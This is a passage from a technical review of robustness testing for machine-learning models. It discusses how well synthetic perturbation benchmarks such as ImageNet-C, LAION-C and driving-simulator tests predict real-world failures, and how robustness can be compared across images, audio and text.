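A published list of perturbations also becomes less informative as developers learn what is on it. A developer can follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on ImageNet-C's perturbations and still train on very similar ones.

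*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives the example of training methods that overlay several shifted copies of a picture. The result looks like motion blur, and networks trained this way do much better on the motion-blur test, even though their training included no operation called motion blur.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues run pictures through a neural network before and after an alteration t and average the change in the network's internal features. Call this average f(t). The distance between a training method and a test perturbation c is then

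d = min ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where the minimum runs over many alterations a that the training method can produce. They use the closest alteration instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

One study trained models on small photographs, using 512 combinations of nine common alterations. For 12 of ImageNet-C's 15 perturbations, the distance between the training alterations and the perturbation had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error, so models usually did better on a perturbation when their training alterations resembled it more closely.

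Next, they wrote 30 new perturbations and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard and wave patterns. They set the severities so that a normally trained network would make about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 networks on full-sized photographs.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New perturbations | Gain over standard, ImageNet-C | Gain over standard, new |
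|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of noise to the training images, scores as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new perturbations it keeps only about an eighth of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. The new perturbations are probably not harder in general, because networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as a different design or more data, did not do consistently worse on them.

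Mintun and colleagues also use this idea to explain why Taori's group and Hendrycks's group disagreed. Robustness should carry over from a simulated condition to a real one if the network represents the two similarly, and the two groups used different real images. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on real images, but the blurry photographs and the French shops fit it well. They recommend using one set of perturbations for development and a dissimilar set for the final test.

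Training on pictures from the web makes a benchmark less informative in a different way. In 2019, most models tested on ImageNet-C had been trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Later models were trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, many of them already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION, and easily found pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similarly degraded pictures.

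LAION-C is a replacement for ImageNet-C that uses six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The others add digital glitches, geometric shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models' scores also differ far more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. After further training on the six distortions, one large model improved from 51% to 94% on the vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on the stickers. These gains show that the altered pictures still contain enough information to recognise the object, but also that LAION-C would quickly become less useful as a test if developers trained on it.

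Li and colleagues compared the models with 19 students, who sorted pictures into 16 classes in 11,400 trials. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds. The best model and the best student did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people did better on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did much better. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on distorted pictures. But the models' mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use clues such as the background.

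A benchmark like this stays unfamiliar to models because it contains images that rarely occur in real use. It may show how a model copes with surprises, but patients will not send mosaics to the skin clinic. The clinic should not object if its model has already seen millions of blurred pictures, because that experience will help with blurred pictures from patients. However, a test with blurred pictures can then no longer show how the model would handle a problem that is new to it.

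Keeping test data secret slows the loss of a test's predictive value as developers train for it. Saini and colleagues do not release their newly recorded test audio, so nobody else can train on it. Developers can still train on similar simulated rooms, which is harmless if they want to prepare their models for real rooms.

### From a wrong answer to a crash

The effect of a model's errors depends on what the rest of the system does with them. A car's camera takes many pictures per second, so the steering command based on the next picture may correct a single bad one. But small steering errors that are always in the same direction can push the car off the road.

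Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types of perturbation from earlier work and tested 32. They measured how well the SegFormer model labelled the pixels of computer-generated street scenes. They also had another model, DAVE-2, steer and accelerate a simulated car on ten roads while software perturbed every image, using five levels of severity. They ran this driving test in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and trained DAVE-2 separately for each.

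The table gives the pixel-labelling score (IoU, where 1 is perfect) and the share of drives that reached the end of the road.

| Perturbation | Pixel labels | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
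| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise damaged the pixel labels about as much as any perturbation on the list, but it caused hardly any cars to fail. Snow barely affected the labels, yet it stopped 70% of the drives in Udacity. Testing only the pixel labels would therefore have made impulse noise look more dangerous than snow.

This comparison is loose because SegFormer is not part of the system that drives the car. The two models do different tasks and were trained on different images, so some of the mismatch would probably remain even if neither test involved driving. The difference between the simulators is just as large, with 30% of drives completed in simulated snow in one and 96% in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that one reason is how each simulator models the car's movement. A driving result is therefore specific to a combination of model, car and road,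 and both cars here were simulated.

The share of completed drives also leaves out how well the cars drove and why they failed. With Gaussian noise, 86% of the cars in Udacity reached the end, but their position in the lane was about sixteen times as unsteady as normal. With stronger colours in Donkey Car, more than half the drives failed because the car was too slow, although none left the road.

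A similar mismatch can occur inside a medical system. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) ranked simulated scanner faults by how much they changed models' internal representations and by how much they changed the outlines that a separate program drew. The two rankings only partly agreed. Ghost images, which are faint repeated copies of the anatomy, harmed the outlines most.

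Many of the perturbations in the driving study are unlike anything a driver meets. Lambertenghi and colleagues removed the most extreme, such as upside-down roads and pictures redrawn in an artist's style, but kept zigzag lines, scrambled wave patterns and swapped colours. They also kept sideways shifts of the picture, which caused the most failures in Udacity, where only 20% of drives succeeded. In the same paper, they criticise an earlier tool for using such shifts, which they say don't correspond to realistic driving. A shift could perhaps represent a camera knocked out of position, but then it should stay the same for the whole drive.

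### Finding faults without forecasting accuracy

Perturbation tests can help developers find and fix a model's weaknesses even if they don't predict how often it will fail in real use. Crash tests are useful in the same way, because they show engineers where to strengthen a car's frame without estimating how many accidents the car will have. Taori and colleagues, whose results are the best-known argument against relying on synthetic tests, warn readers not to conclude that research on these tests should stop. Adversarial perturbations, for example, are a security problem whether or not they predict accuracy on new photographs.

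The driving study offers some evidence that unrealistic perturbations can help to repair a system. After extra training with them, DAVE-2 completed 57% of drives in the simulator's fog, up from 14%, and 78% in rain, up from 42%. But its completion rate in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%. The extra training used new roads, and the study didn't include a model trained on the same roads without perturbations, so part of the gain may come from the roads. The largest reported improvement, from 5% to 85% in darkness, probably contains a misprint. The other percentages are consistent with a total of 14 roads, so the seven failures listed for darkness would give a completion rate of 50% rather than 5%.

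Perturbed data can reveal a model's faults, but passing the test doesn't show that the model will work in real use. If a model misses a pedestrian whom everyone can see through simulated snow, the fault exists, however artificial the snow looks. A model that passes may still fail in real snow or in a condition that nobody simulated. Developers with limited time also need to know which faults to repair first, which depends on how often and how severely each condition occurs in use. In NoiseQA, tests with simulated questions revealed real weaknesses in both speech and typing but ranked them in the wrong order.

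A small sample of real inputs can correct that order. If the skin clinic collected 200 shaky photographs from patients and had a dermatologist label them, it would know the model's accuracy on such pictures to within about 6 percentage points. The clinic could then tell whether 76% was roughly right or far too high, and whether the blur operator needs a longer smear.

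## Can robustness be compared across images, audio and text?

In a 2023 conference paper, Lambert and colleagues perturbed one image, one audio and one text dataset at several intensities. Stronger perturbations lowered performance in all three modalities, but the relation between strength and loss of performance varied with the model, the dataset and the perturbation. Testers cannot say which modality is the most robust, because they have no common scale across modalities for the strength of perturbations or for the loss of performance. A parcel company, for example, could use such a comparison to decide whether customers should report damage by photograph, by phone or in writing.

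### Decibels, pixels and letters

Testers measure added sound in decibels, image distortion with metrics such as PSNR or LPIPS, and text edits by the share of letters or words changed. No formula converts between these measures, so testers can't calculate, for example, how many typing errors are equivalent to 10 dB of traffic noise.

Even a shared unit doesn't solve the problem. Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025), in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, perturb the sound and the picture of video clips together, and one of their perturbations adds Gaussian noise to both. For the sound, the five levels are signal-to-noise ratios from 40 dB down to 0 dB. For the picture, they reuse ImageNet-C's settings, where the noise has a standard deviation σ between 0.08 and 0.38. These settings can be converted to decibels with

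SNR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / σ²)

Suppose a picture's pixel values have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its signal power is 0.45² + 0.25² = 0.265 if the mean brightness counts as part of the signal, and 0.25² ≈ 0.063 if only the variation around the mean counts.

| Level | Sound | Picture, brightness counted | Picture, only variation counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 dB | 16 dB | 10 dB |
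| 2 | 30 dB | 13 dB | 6 dB |
| 3 | 20 dB | 9 dB | 3 dB |
| 4 | 10 dB | 6 dB | 0 dB |
| 5 | 0 dB | 3 dB | −4 dB |

At level 1, the sound has 10,000 times the power of the noise, so few listeners would notice the hiss, while the picture has at most about 40 times the power of its noise. The levels span 40 dB for sound and less than 14 dB for pictures. The choice between the last two columns changes the picture results by another 6 dB. Sound doesn't require this choice because a recording's samples average about zero. A model may therefore lose more accuracy from "level 1 noise" in pictures than in sound simply because the pictures contain much more noise relative to the signal.

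Text has no equivalent of noise power. A tester can count edited letters, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Severity levels are already uneven within images, so the same level number is even less comparable across modalities.

### The same loss on two scales

Suppose an image model sorts photographs into ten equally common classes and a text model sorts reviews into two. Both are 90% accurate on clean inputs. Perturbation lowers the image model's accuracy to 50% and the text model's to 70%.

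| | Images, ten classes | Text, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy under perturbation | 50% | 70% |
| Points lost | 40 | 20 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 56% | 78% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 10% | 50% |
| Share kept above guessing | 50% | 50% |

The text model seems far more robust until the tester allows for guessing. With C for clean accuracy, P for accuracy under perturbation and g for the accuracy of a guess, the last row is

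(P − g) / (C − g)

or 40/80 for the images and 20/40 for the text. To see why this makes sense, suppose a model knows the answer for a share k of the inputs and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k shows that the image model knew 89% of the answers before perturbation and 44% after, while the text model knew 80% and then 40%. Each lost half of what it knew.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is often false. If blurred photographs still allow the image model to narrow ten classes down to two, and it then guesses between them, it also scores 50%. It has recognised something in every photograph, but the formula gives it the same score as a model that recognised fewer than half of them and nothing in the others. With two classes, a model can't narrow down the options without finding the answer. The right value of g also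 depends on how common each class is. If 80% of the reviews are positive, a model can score 80% without reading them by always answering "positive", so a score of 70% is worse than that.

The choice of score also matters in published results. Maharana and colleagues report absolute robustness, which is 1 minus the drop in points divided by 100, and relative robustness, which is the share of the clean score that a model keeps. Wav2CLIP, a model that matches sounds and pictures with written labels, has an absolute robustness of 0.98 on AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips, but a relative robustness of 0.55. The two differ so much because its clean score was only about 3 out of 100, so it could drop by at most about 3 points.

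Maharana and colleagues also note that models lose less performance on AudioSet than on the VGGSound and Kinetics-Sounds datasets. The results for CAV-MAE, an audio-visual network, show how much this comparison depends on the score used.

| Collection | Clean score | Under perturbation | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | 49.9 | 32.0 | 18 | 36% |
| VGGSound | 65.5 | 35.5 | 30 | 46% |
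| Kinetics-Sounds | 88.1 | 58.2 | 30 | 34% |

Measured in points, scores clearly fell least on AudioSet, but as a share of the clean score, CAV-MAE lost slightly more there than on Kinetics-Sounds. AudioSet is also scored by mean average precision rather than accuracy, because a clip can have several correct labels. Maharana and colleagues suggest that mean average precision is less sensitive to small changes than accuracy, and that training on AudioSet's noisy clips prepared the models for perturbation. Both explanations are plausible, and comparing datasets can't separate their effects.

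### Why word error rate fits neither scale

Speech recognition has no set of classes, so it has no g to subtract. Subtracting the word error rate from 100% gives a kind of accuracy, but it can be negative because the error rate can exceed 100%.

Suppose a perturbation raises a speech recogniser's word error rate from 5% to 25%, and every error is a substituted word. The share of correct words falls from 95% to 75%, so the recogniser keeps 79% of its word accuracy, though it makes five times as many errors. If errors occur independently from word to word, the chance of getting a ten-word sentence completely right falls from 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% to 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%, so the recogniser keeps about 9% of its sentence accuracy. Compared with an image model that keeps 56% of its accuracy, the recogniser is much more robust if the tester counts words but much less robust if the tester counts sentences.

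The parcel company could avoid this problem by giving the transcript to the program that sorts written complaints and scoring whether the complaint goes to the right department. Photographs, calls and messages would then be scored on the same measure, with the same chance level. But the score for calls would depend on both the recogniser and the sorting program. If the sorting program only looks for words such as "broken", most of the recogniser's mistakes would not affect the score.

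### One dataset cannot stand for a modality

Even if perturbation strengths and scores were comparable across modalities, an experiment with one dataset per modality could not separate the effect of modality from other differences. The image task might be easier than the text task, the models differ in size and design, and their training data may have contained many typing errors but few echoes.

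Easy tasks tend to make a model look robust. A classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 95% and "cat" 5% can lose a lot of confidence and still answer "dog", whereas one that starts at 55% and 45% changes its answer after a slight disturbance. If the image model is confident about most photographs in a test and the audio model is unsure about most recordings, the image model will seem more robust even if the perturbations disturb both models equally.

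Comparing robustness across modalities requires many datasets in each one. Enlarging a single dataset isn't enough, because a million photographs from one collection are still only one example of an image task. In the Chalmers thesis, higher generic scores went with better accuracy in audio and worse accuracy in images, but each modality had only one dataset, so the difference may come from the datasets rather than the modalities.

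Perturbations can also be more realistic for one type of input than for another. In NoiseQA, for example, simulated typing did more damage than simulated speech, but the order was reversed with real typing and speech.

### Matching perturbations through people

A tester could use human performance to equalise perturbation strength across images, audio and text. They would increase each perturbation until people's accuracy fell by a fixed amount, say from 98% to 90%, and then compare the models at those settings. This method is attractive because one group of participants can set the scale for all three modalities.

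The scale depends on how the tester presents the material, though. People can reread a sentence, but they usually hear a recording once. Pictures can be shown for any length of time, and no viewing time clearly corresponds to hearing a sentence once. The method also fails for tasks that few people can do, such as detecting faulty DNA repair from stained tissue. It can only show how a model compares with people in each modality. A speech model might fall further behind people than an image model does because people are unusually good at understanding speech in noise.

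A human test by Maharana and colleagues shows what such a comparison requires. Thirty volunteers watched 30 clips at the highest severity, chose from 20 possible labels for each, and were right about 89% of the time. CAV-MAE scored 36% at that severity, but it was tested on the whole collection with 309 possible labels. The volunteers' easier choice accounts for an unknown part of the gap. They also never saw clips in which only the sound or only the picture was damaged, so their results can't be used to match one modality with the other.

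A seemingly simpler approach is to set each perturbation to the point where people just begin to notice it. This point can be measured for images and audio, but the perturbation is usually so mild that it wouldn't reduce many models' performance. The approach hardly works for text, because there is no gradual transition between a correct letter and a wrong one. Replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" is invisible to people but can still reduce a model's performance. Everyone notices when an image becomes much darker, yet this hardly affected the vision-language models in *VLM-RobustBench*.

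### Matching by frequency in use

For practical decisions, it makes more sense to match perturbations by how often they occur. The parcel company could measure the blur in its customers' photographs, the background noise in their calls and the typing errors in their messages, then set each perturbation to a strength that only one report in twenty exceeds. Perturbations would then count as equally strong if they were equally rare, a definition that works in any modality.

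If the company scores each system by how often it sends a report to the right department, it might find that at that setting its photograph system is correct for 84% of reports, its phone system for 78% and its text system for 90%. These figures are invented, but results like them would give the company a good reason to prefer text. They would not show that text models are generally more robust, since a company whose customers call from quiet offices and type on small phones might get the opposite order. The groups of customers also need to match. If people phone mainly about complicated problems, calls will be harder to sort even without noise, so the company should ask the same few hundred people to report the same damage in all three ways.

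This method takes more work than the others because it requires collecting and measuring real inputs for every modality. A weighted average over all conditions, as in the skin clinic's example, would use the same measurements without relying on a single cut-off.

### Ranks and the shape of curves

Testers could also stop comparing amounts and instead rank the models within each modality. This wouldn't rank the modalities themselves, but testers could use it to check whether larger models are more robust in every modality. Larger models tended to be more robust in Speech Robust Bench, while in Brittlebench they coped only slightly better with typing errors. Comparing these two results is reasonable because each involves only one modality, although "larger" may mean something different in each.

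Comparing the shapes of severity curves across images, audio and text can mislead, because the tester's choice of severity levels can create the shape. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% minus 5 points for each pixel of blur. If the four severity levels are 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels, accuracy falls in a straight line from 85% to 70%. If they are 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, the same model's accuracy is 85%, 80%, 70% and 50%, and the curve steepens when plotted against level number.

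| Level | Blur, even steps | Accuracy | Blur, growing steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pixels | 80% | 1 pixel | 85% |
| 2 | 4 pixels | 70% | 2 pixels | 80% |
| 3 | 6 pixels | 60% | 4 pixels | 70% |
| 4 | 8 pixels | 50% | 7 pixels | 55% |
| 5 | 10 pixels | 40% | 10 pixels | 40% |

When both series are plotted against the level number, the first falls in a straight line and the second falls increasingly steeply, although the model and the operator are the same. A tester can make almost any steadily falling curve match the shape of any other with the same end points by changing the spacing of the levels.

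If accuracy falls whenever the perturbation gets stronger, the curve slopes downward however the levels are spaced, as long as they stay in order. Lambert and colleagues found that stronger perturbations went with lower performance in every modality, and this comparison therefore needs no common unit. Their finding that the relation varied is harder to interpret, because a difference between two perturbations could come from how the testers spaced the levels. Spacing could not explain a difference between two models tested on the same altered files.

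The same reasoning supports comparing models only within a modality. A tester can give two speech recognisers the same recordings and score them in the same unit. The parcel company would learn which recogniser to buy, which is enough for many buyers, but not whether to use one at all.

### One model that reads and looks

Testing a single model that accepts several modalities avoids many of these obstacles. The tester can perturb the image in one run and the text in another, while keeping the model, the questions and the scoring method the same. The perturbations may still be stronger in one modality than in another, and the results still depend on how well the list of perturbations was chosen.

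*Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, first published in 2022, is an early comparison of robustness across images and text. Qiu and colleagues applied 17 image perturbations and 16 text perturbations to five tasks and tested twelve models, all now old. Their main conclusion was that the models were more sensitive to changes in images than in text.

The results for TCL, a model they tested on three of the tasks, show why that conclusion is too general. In retrieval, the model has to find the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption, and the score is the sum of six percentages, so the maximum is 600. In visual reasoning, it decides whether a sentence is true of two pictures. In visual entailment, it decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The last two columns give the average share of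 the clean score that TCL lost. In the first two rows, TCL had extra training for retrieval.

| Task | Clean score | Loss, images perturbed | Loss, text perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | 573 of 600 | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| Retrieval, COCO | 497 of 600 | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| Visual reasoning | 81.3% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| Visual entailment | 80.3% | 4.3% | 8.2% |

Image perturbations did more harm than text perturbations in retrieval, but less in the other two tasks. One possible reason is that a retrieval model can find a caption from a few intact words, while a single word such as "two" or "left" may determine whether a sentence is true. CLIP without extra training was an exception in retrieval, as text perturbations harmed it more on both collections.

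The averages also depend on which perturbations are included. Five of the 16 text perturbations rewrite the whole sentence, for example in a more formal style, and they lower TCL's performance on Flickr30K by only about 0.9%. The six that alter characters lower it by 11.6% on average, more than the image perturbations do. If Qiu and colleagues had used only the character perturbations for text, they would have found TCL more sensitive to changes in text than in images.

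The quality check may also have made the text perturbations milder. Software compared each edited sentence with the original and tried again, up to 100 times, if the meaning seemed to have changed too much. It dropped sentences that never passed. The images went through no such filter. Ten volunteers later judged that 99% of the perturbed pairs still belonged together, which shows that few labels had become wrong but not that the images and text were equally damaged.

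Qiu and colleagues compared the strength of perturbations only for images. They measured the altered pictures with SSIM and LPIPS and concluded that all the perturbations reduced image quality to the same degree, so differences in harm must come from the nature of each perturbation. Their own measurements contradict the claim of equal degradation. At severity 5, LPIPS, which is higher when an image differs more from the original, was 0.61 for motion blur and 0.99 for Gaussian noise. The claim that the nature of the perturbation matters is better supported. Zoom blur was usually the most harmful perturbation although its LPIPS was only 0.69, so measured distortion clearly doesn't explain everything. These measurements don't provide a scale that also covers text.

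The chance level also matters when interpreting results for a model called ALBEF. Its accuracy on visual reasoning fell from 83% to about 53% under image perturbations and 52% under text perturbations, which Qiu and colleagues report as relative losses of around 37%. But the task is to judge whether a sentence is true, and guessing gives about 50%, so ALBEF kept less than a tenth of its lead over guessing. Even brightening the pictures had this effect, while TCL, a closely related model, still got 82% right on the brightened pictures. Qiu and colleagues attribute TCL's advantage to an additional training objective. A fault in the test of ALBEF seems at least as likely, because ALBEF did almost equally badly under mild and severe perturbations of both images and text.

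### Damaging sound and picture together

Real events often affect several kinds of input at once. Rain, for example, covers a camera's lens and drums on the microphone. Maharana and colleagues therefore designed 15 joint perturbations of sound and picture, each at five severities. For smoke, they add a grey haze to the picture and sirens or alarms to the sound. For a crowd, they block parts of the picture with people's outlines and cover the sound with voices. For "interference", they rotate the picture at random and silence parts of the recording, as if someone were fiddling with the equipment.

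They also applied the sound half and the picture half separately. The table shows CAV-MAE's accuracy at severity 5, averaged over the perturbations.

| Collection | Clean | Picture damaged | Sound damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 65.5% | 56.0% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 88.1% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 58.2% |

On VGGSound, damaging the sound lowered performance by 15 points, while damaging the pictures lowered it by 9. On Kinetics-Sounds the order was reversed, with drops of 7 points for sound and 13 for pictures. The network's design, the perturbations and their strengths were the same, so the reversal must come from differences between the datasets. Maharana and colleagues explain that the sound carries more of the useful information in VGGSound, while the pictures carry more in Kinetics-Sounds. A study with one dataset per modality is therefore unlikely to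 show which modality is more fragile in general.

Damaging both channels lowered scores by about 30 points on each dataset, considerably more than the sum of the losses from damaging each channel separately, which was 24 points on VGGSound and 20 on Kinetics-Sounds. When only one channel is damaged, the network can rely on the other, so testing one channel at a time would have underestimated the effect of real rain, which affects both.

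These losses depend on both how badly a perturbation damages a channel and how much the model uses that channel. A model that made no use of sound would lose nothing under any noise and would appear perfectly robust to it. To separate the two effects, a tester could also remove each channel, for instance by replacing the sound with silence, and divide the loss from the perturbation by the loss from removal. Suppose the model loses 30 points without the sound and 15 with noise, while it loses 12 points without the picture and 9 with blur. Noise causes the larger loss in points, but it removes only half of what the model gains from the sound, while blur removes three quarters of what it gains from the picture. The ratio is only a rough guide, because silence is itself an unusual input and may affect the model in its own way.

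The audio and visual parts of the joint perturbations aren't matched in strength either. Level 5 rain combines a certain density of drops with rain noise at 0 dB, but nobody measured whether real rain that dense is also that loud. CAV-MAE also receives ten seconds of sound but only one video frame. A model that sees the whole video might do better when drops cover different parts of each frame.

### Channels that people recognise equally well

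*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) addresses the problem of unequal information by using 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or a guitar, that people can recognise from a video, a recording or a written description. People given only one of these identified the subject 94.5% of the time from real videos, 93.1% from real recordings and 94.4% from text. The three were therefore about equally informative, at least for people.

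Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models, all released in 2024 or 2025, that take video, sound and text together. The test questions require the model to recognise the subject and then recall a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The researchers replaced the content of one, two or all three channels with material about other subjects, so a video of a guitar might come with the sound of thunder. This method doesn't need a common unit for measuring changes to video, sound and text, because every replaced channel is completely wrong.

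With all channels intact, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, replacing the video by 6.1 and replacing the sound by almost nothing. With only one channel intact, the models scored 79.6% for text, 68.7% for video and 36.4% for sound. The three channels were about equally useful to people, so the differences suggest that the models rely heavily on text and make poor use of sound.

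The answer options probably made the task easier and hid some of its difficulty. When two channels are wrong, each of the three may show a different subject, and a person has no obvious reason to believe one over the others. Yet the human annotators nearly always considered the original answer correct, probably because the wrong subjects' answers were often missing from the options, so people and models could work out which channel to trust. When two models were tested without options, accuracy with two wrong channels was more than 60 points lower, but the order of the channels stayed the same.

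Al Nazi and colleagues go further and conclude that sound harms most of the models, because seven of the ten had a negative Shapley value for it. A Shapley value measures how much a channel adds to accuracy on average over all combinations of intact and replaced channels. But when all three channels are replaced, the correct response is nearly always to decline to answer, which the models did about half the time. When only the sound is intact, the correct response is to answer, which they did correctly 36% of the time. Subtracting one figure from the other compares two different skills. If the score with all three channels replaced were instead 20%, the accuracy of guessing among five options, a rough calculation from the averages gives sound a positive value. The results do show that sound helps little when the other channels contradict it.

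They also don't show which channel is most sensitive to ordinary damage. A model that relies on text will make serious errors if the text describes another subject, but it may still correctly process a description full of typing errors. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the written descriptions may also be easier for models in ways that human recognition rates don't measure. This could explain why text matters most here while pictures mattered more in the older retrieval tests.

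Their videos, recordings and descriptions would suit a test with gradual damage. A tester could blur the videos, add noise to the recordings and misspell the descriptions until people recognised the subject from each channel alone in, say, 80% of cases. Running the models with one channel damaged at a time, and again with that channel removed, would show how much of the channel's normal contribution each perturbation takes away. The results would apply to those models, subjects and perturbations, and the test would have to be repeated on several other collections to show whether they hold for images, audio or text in general.
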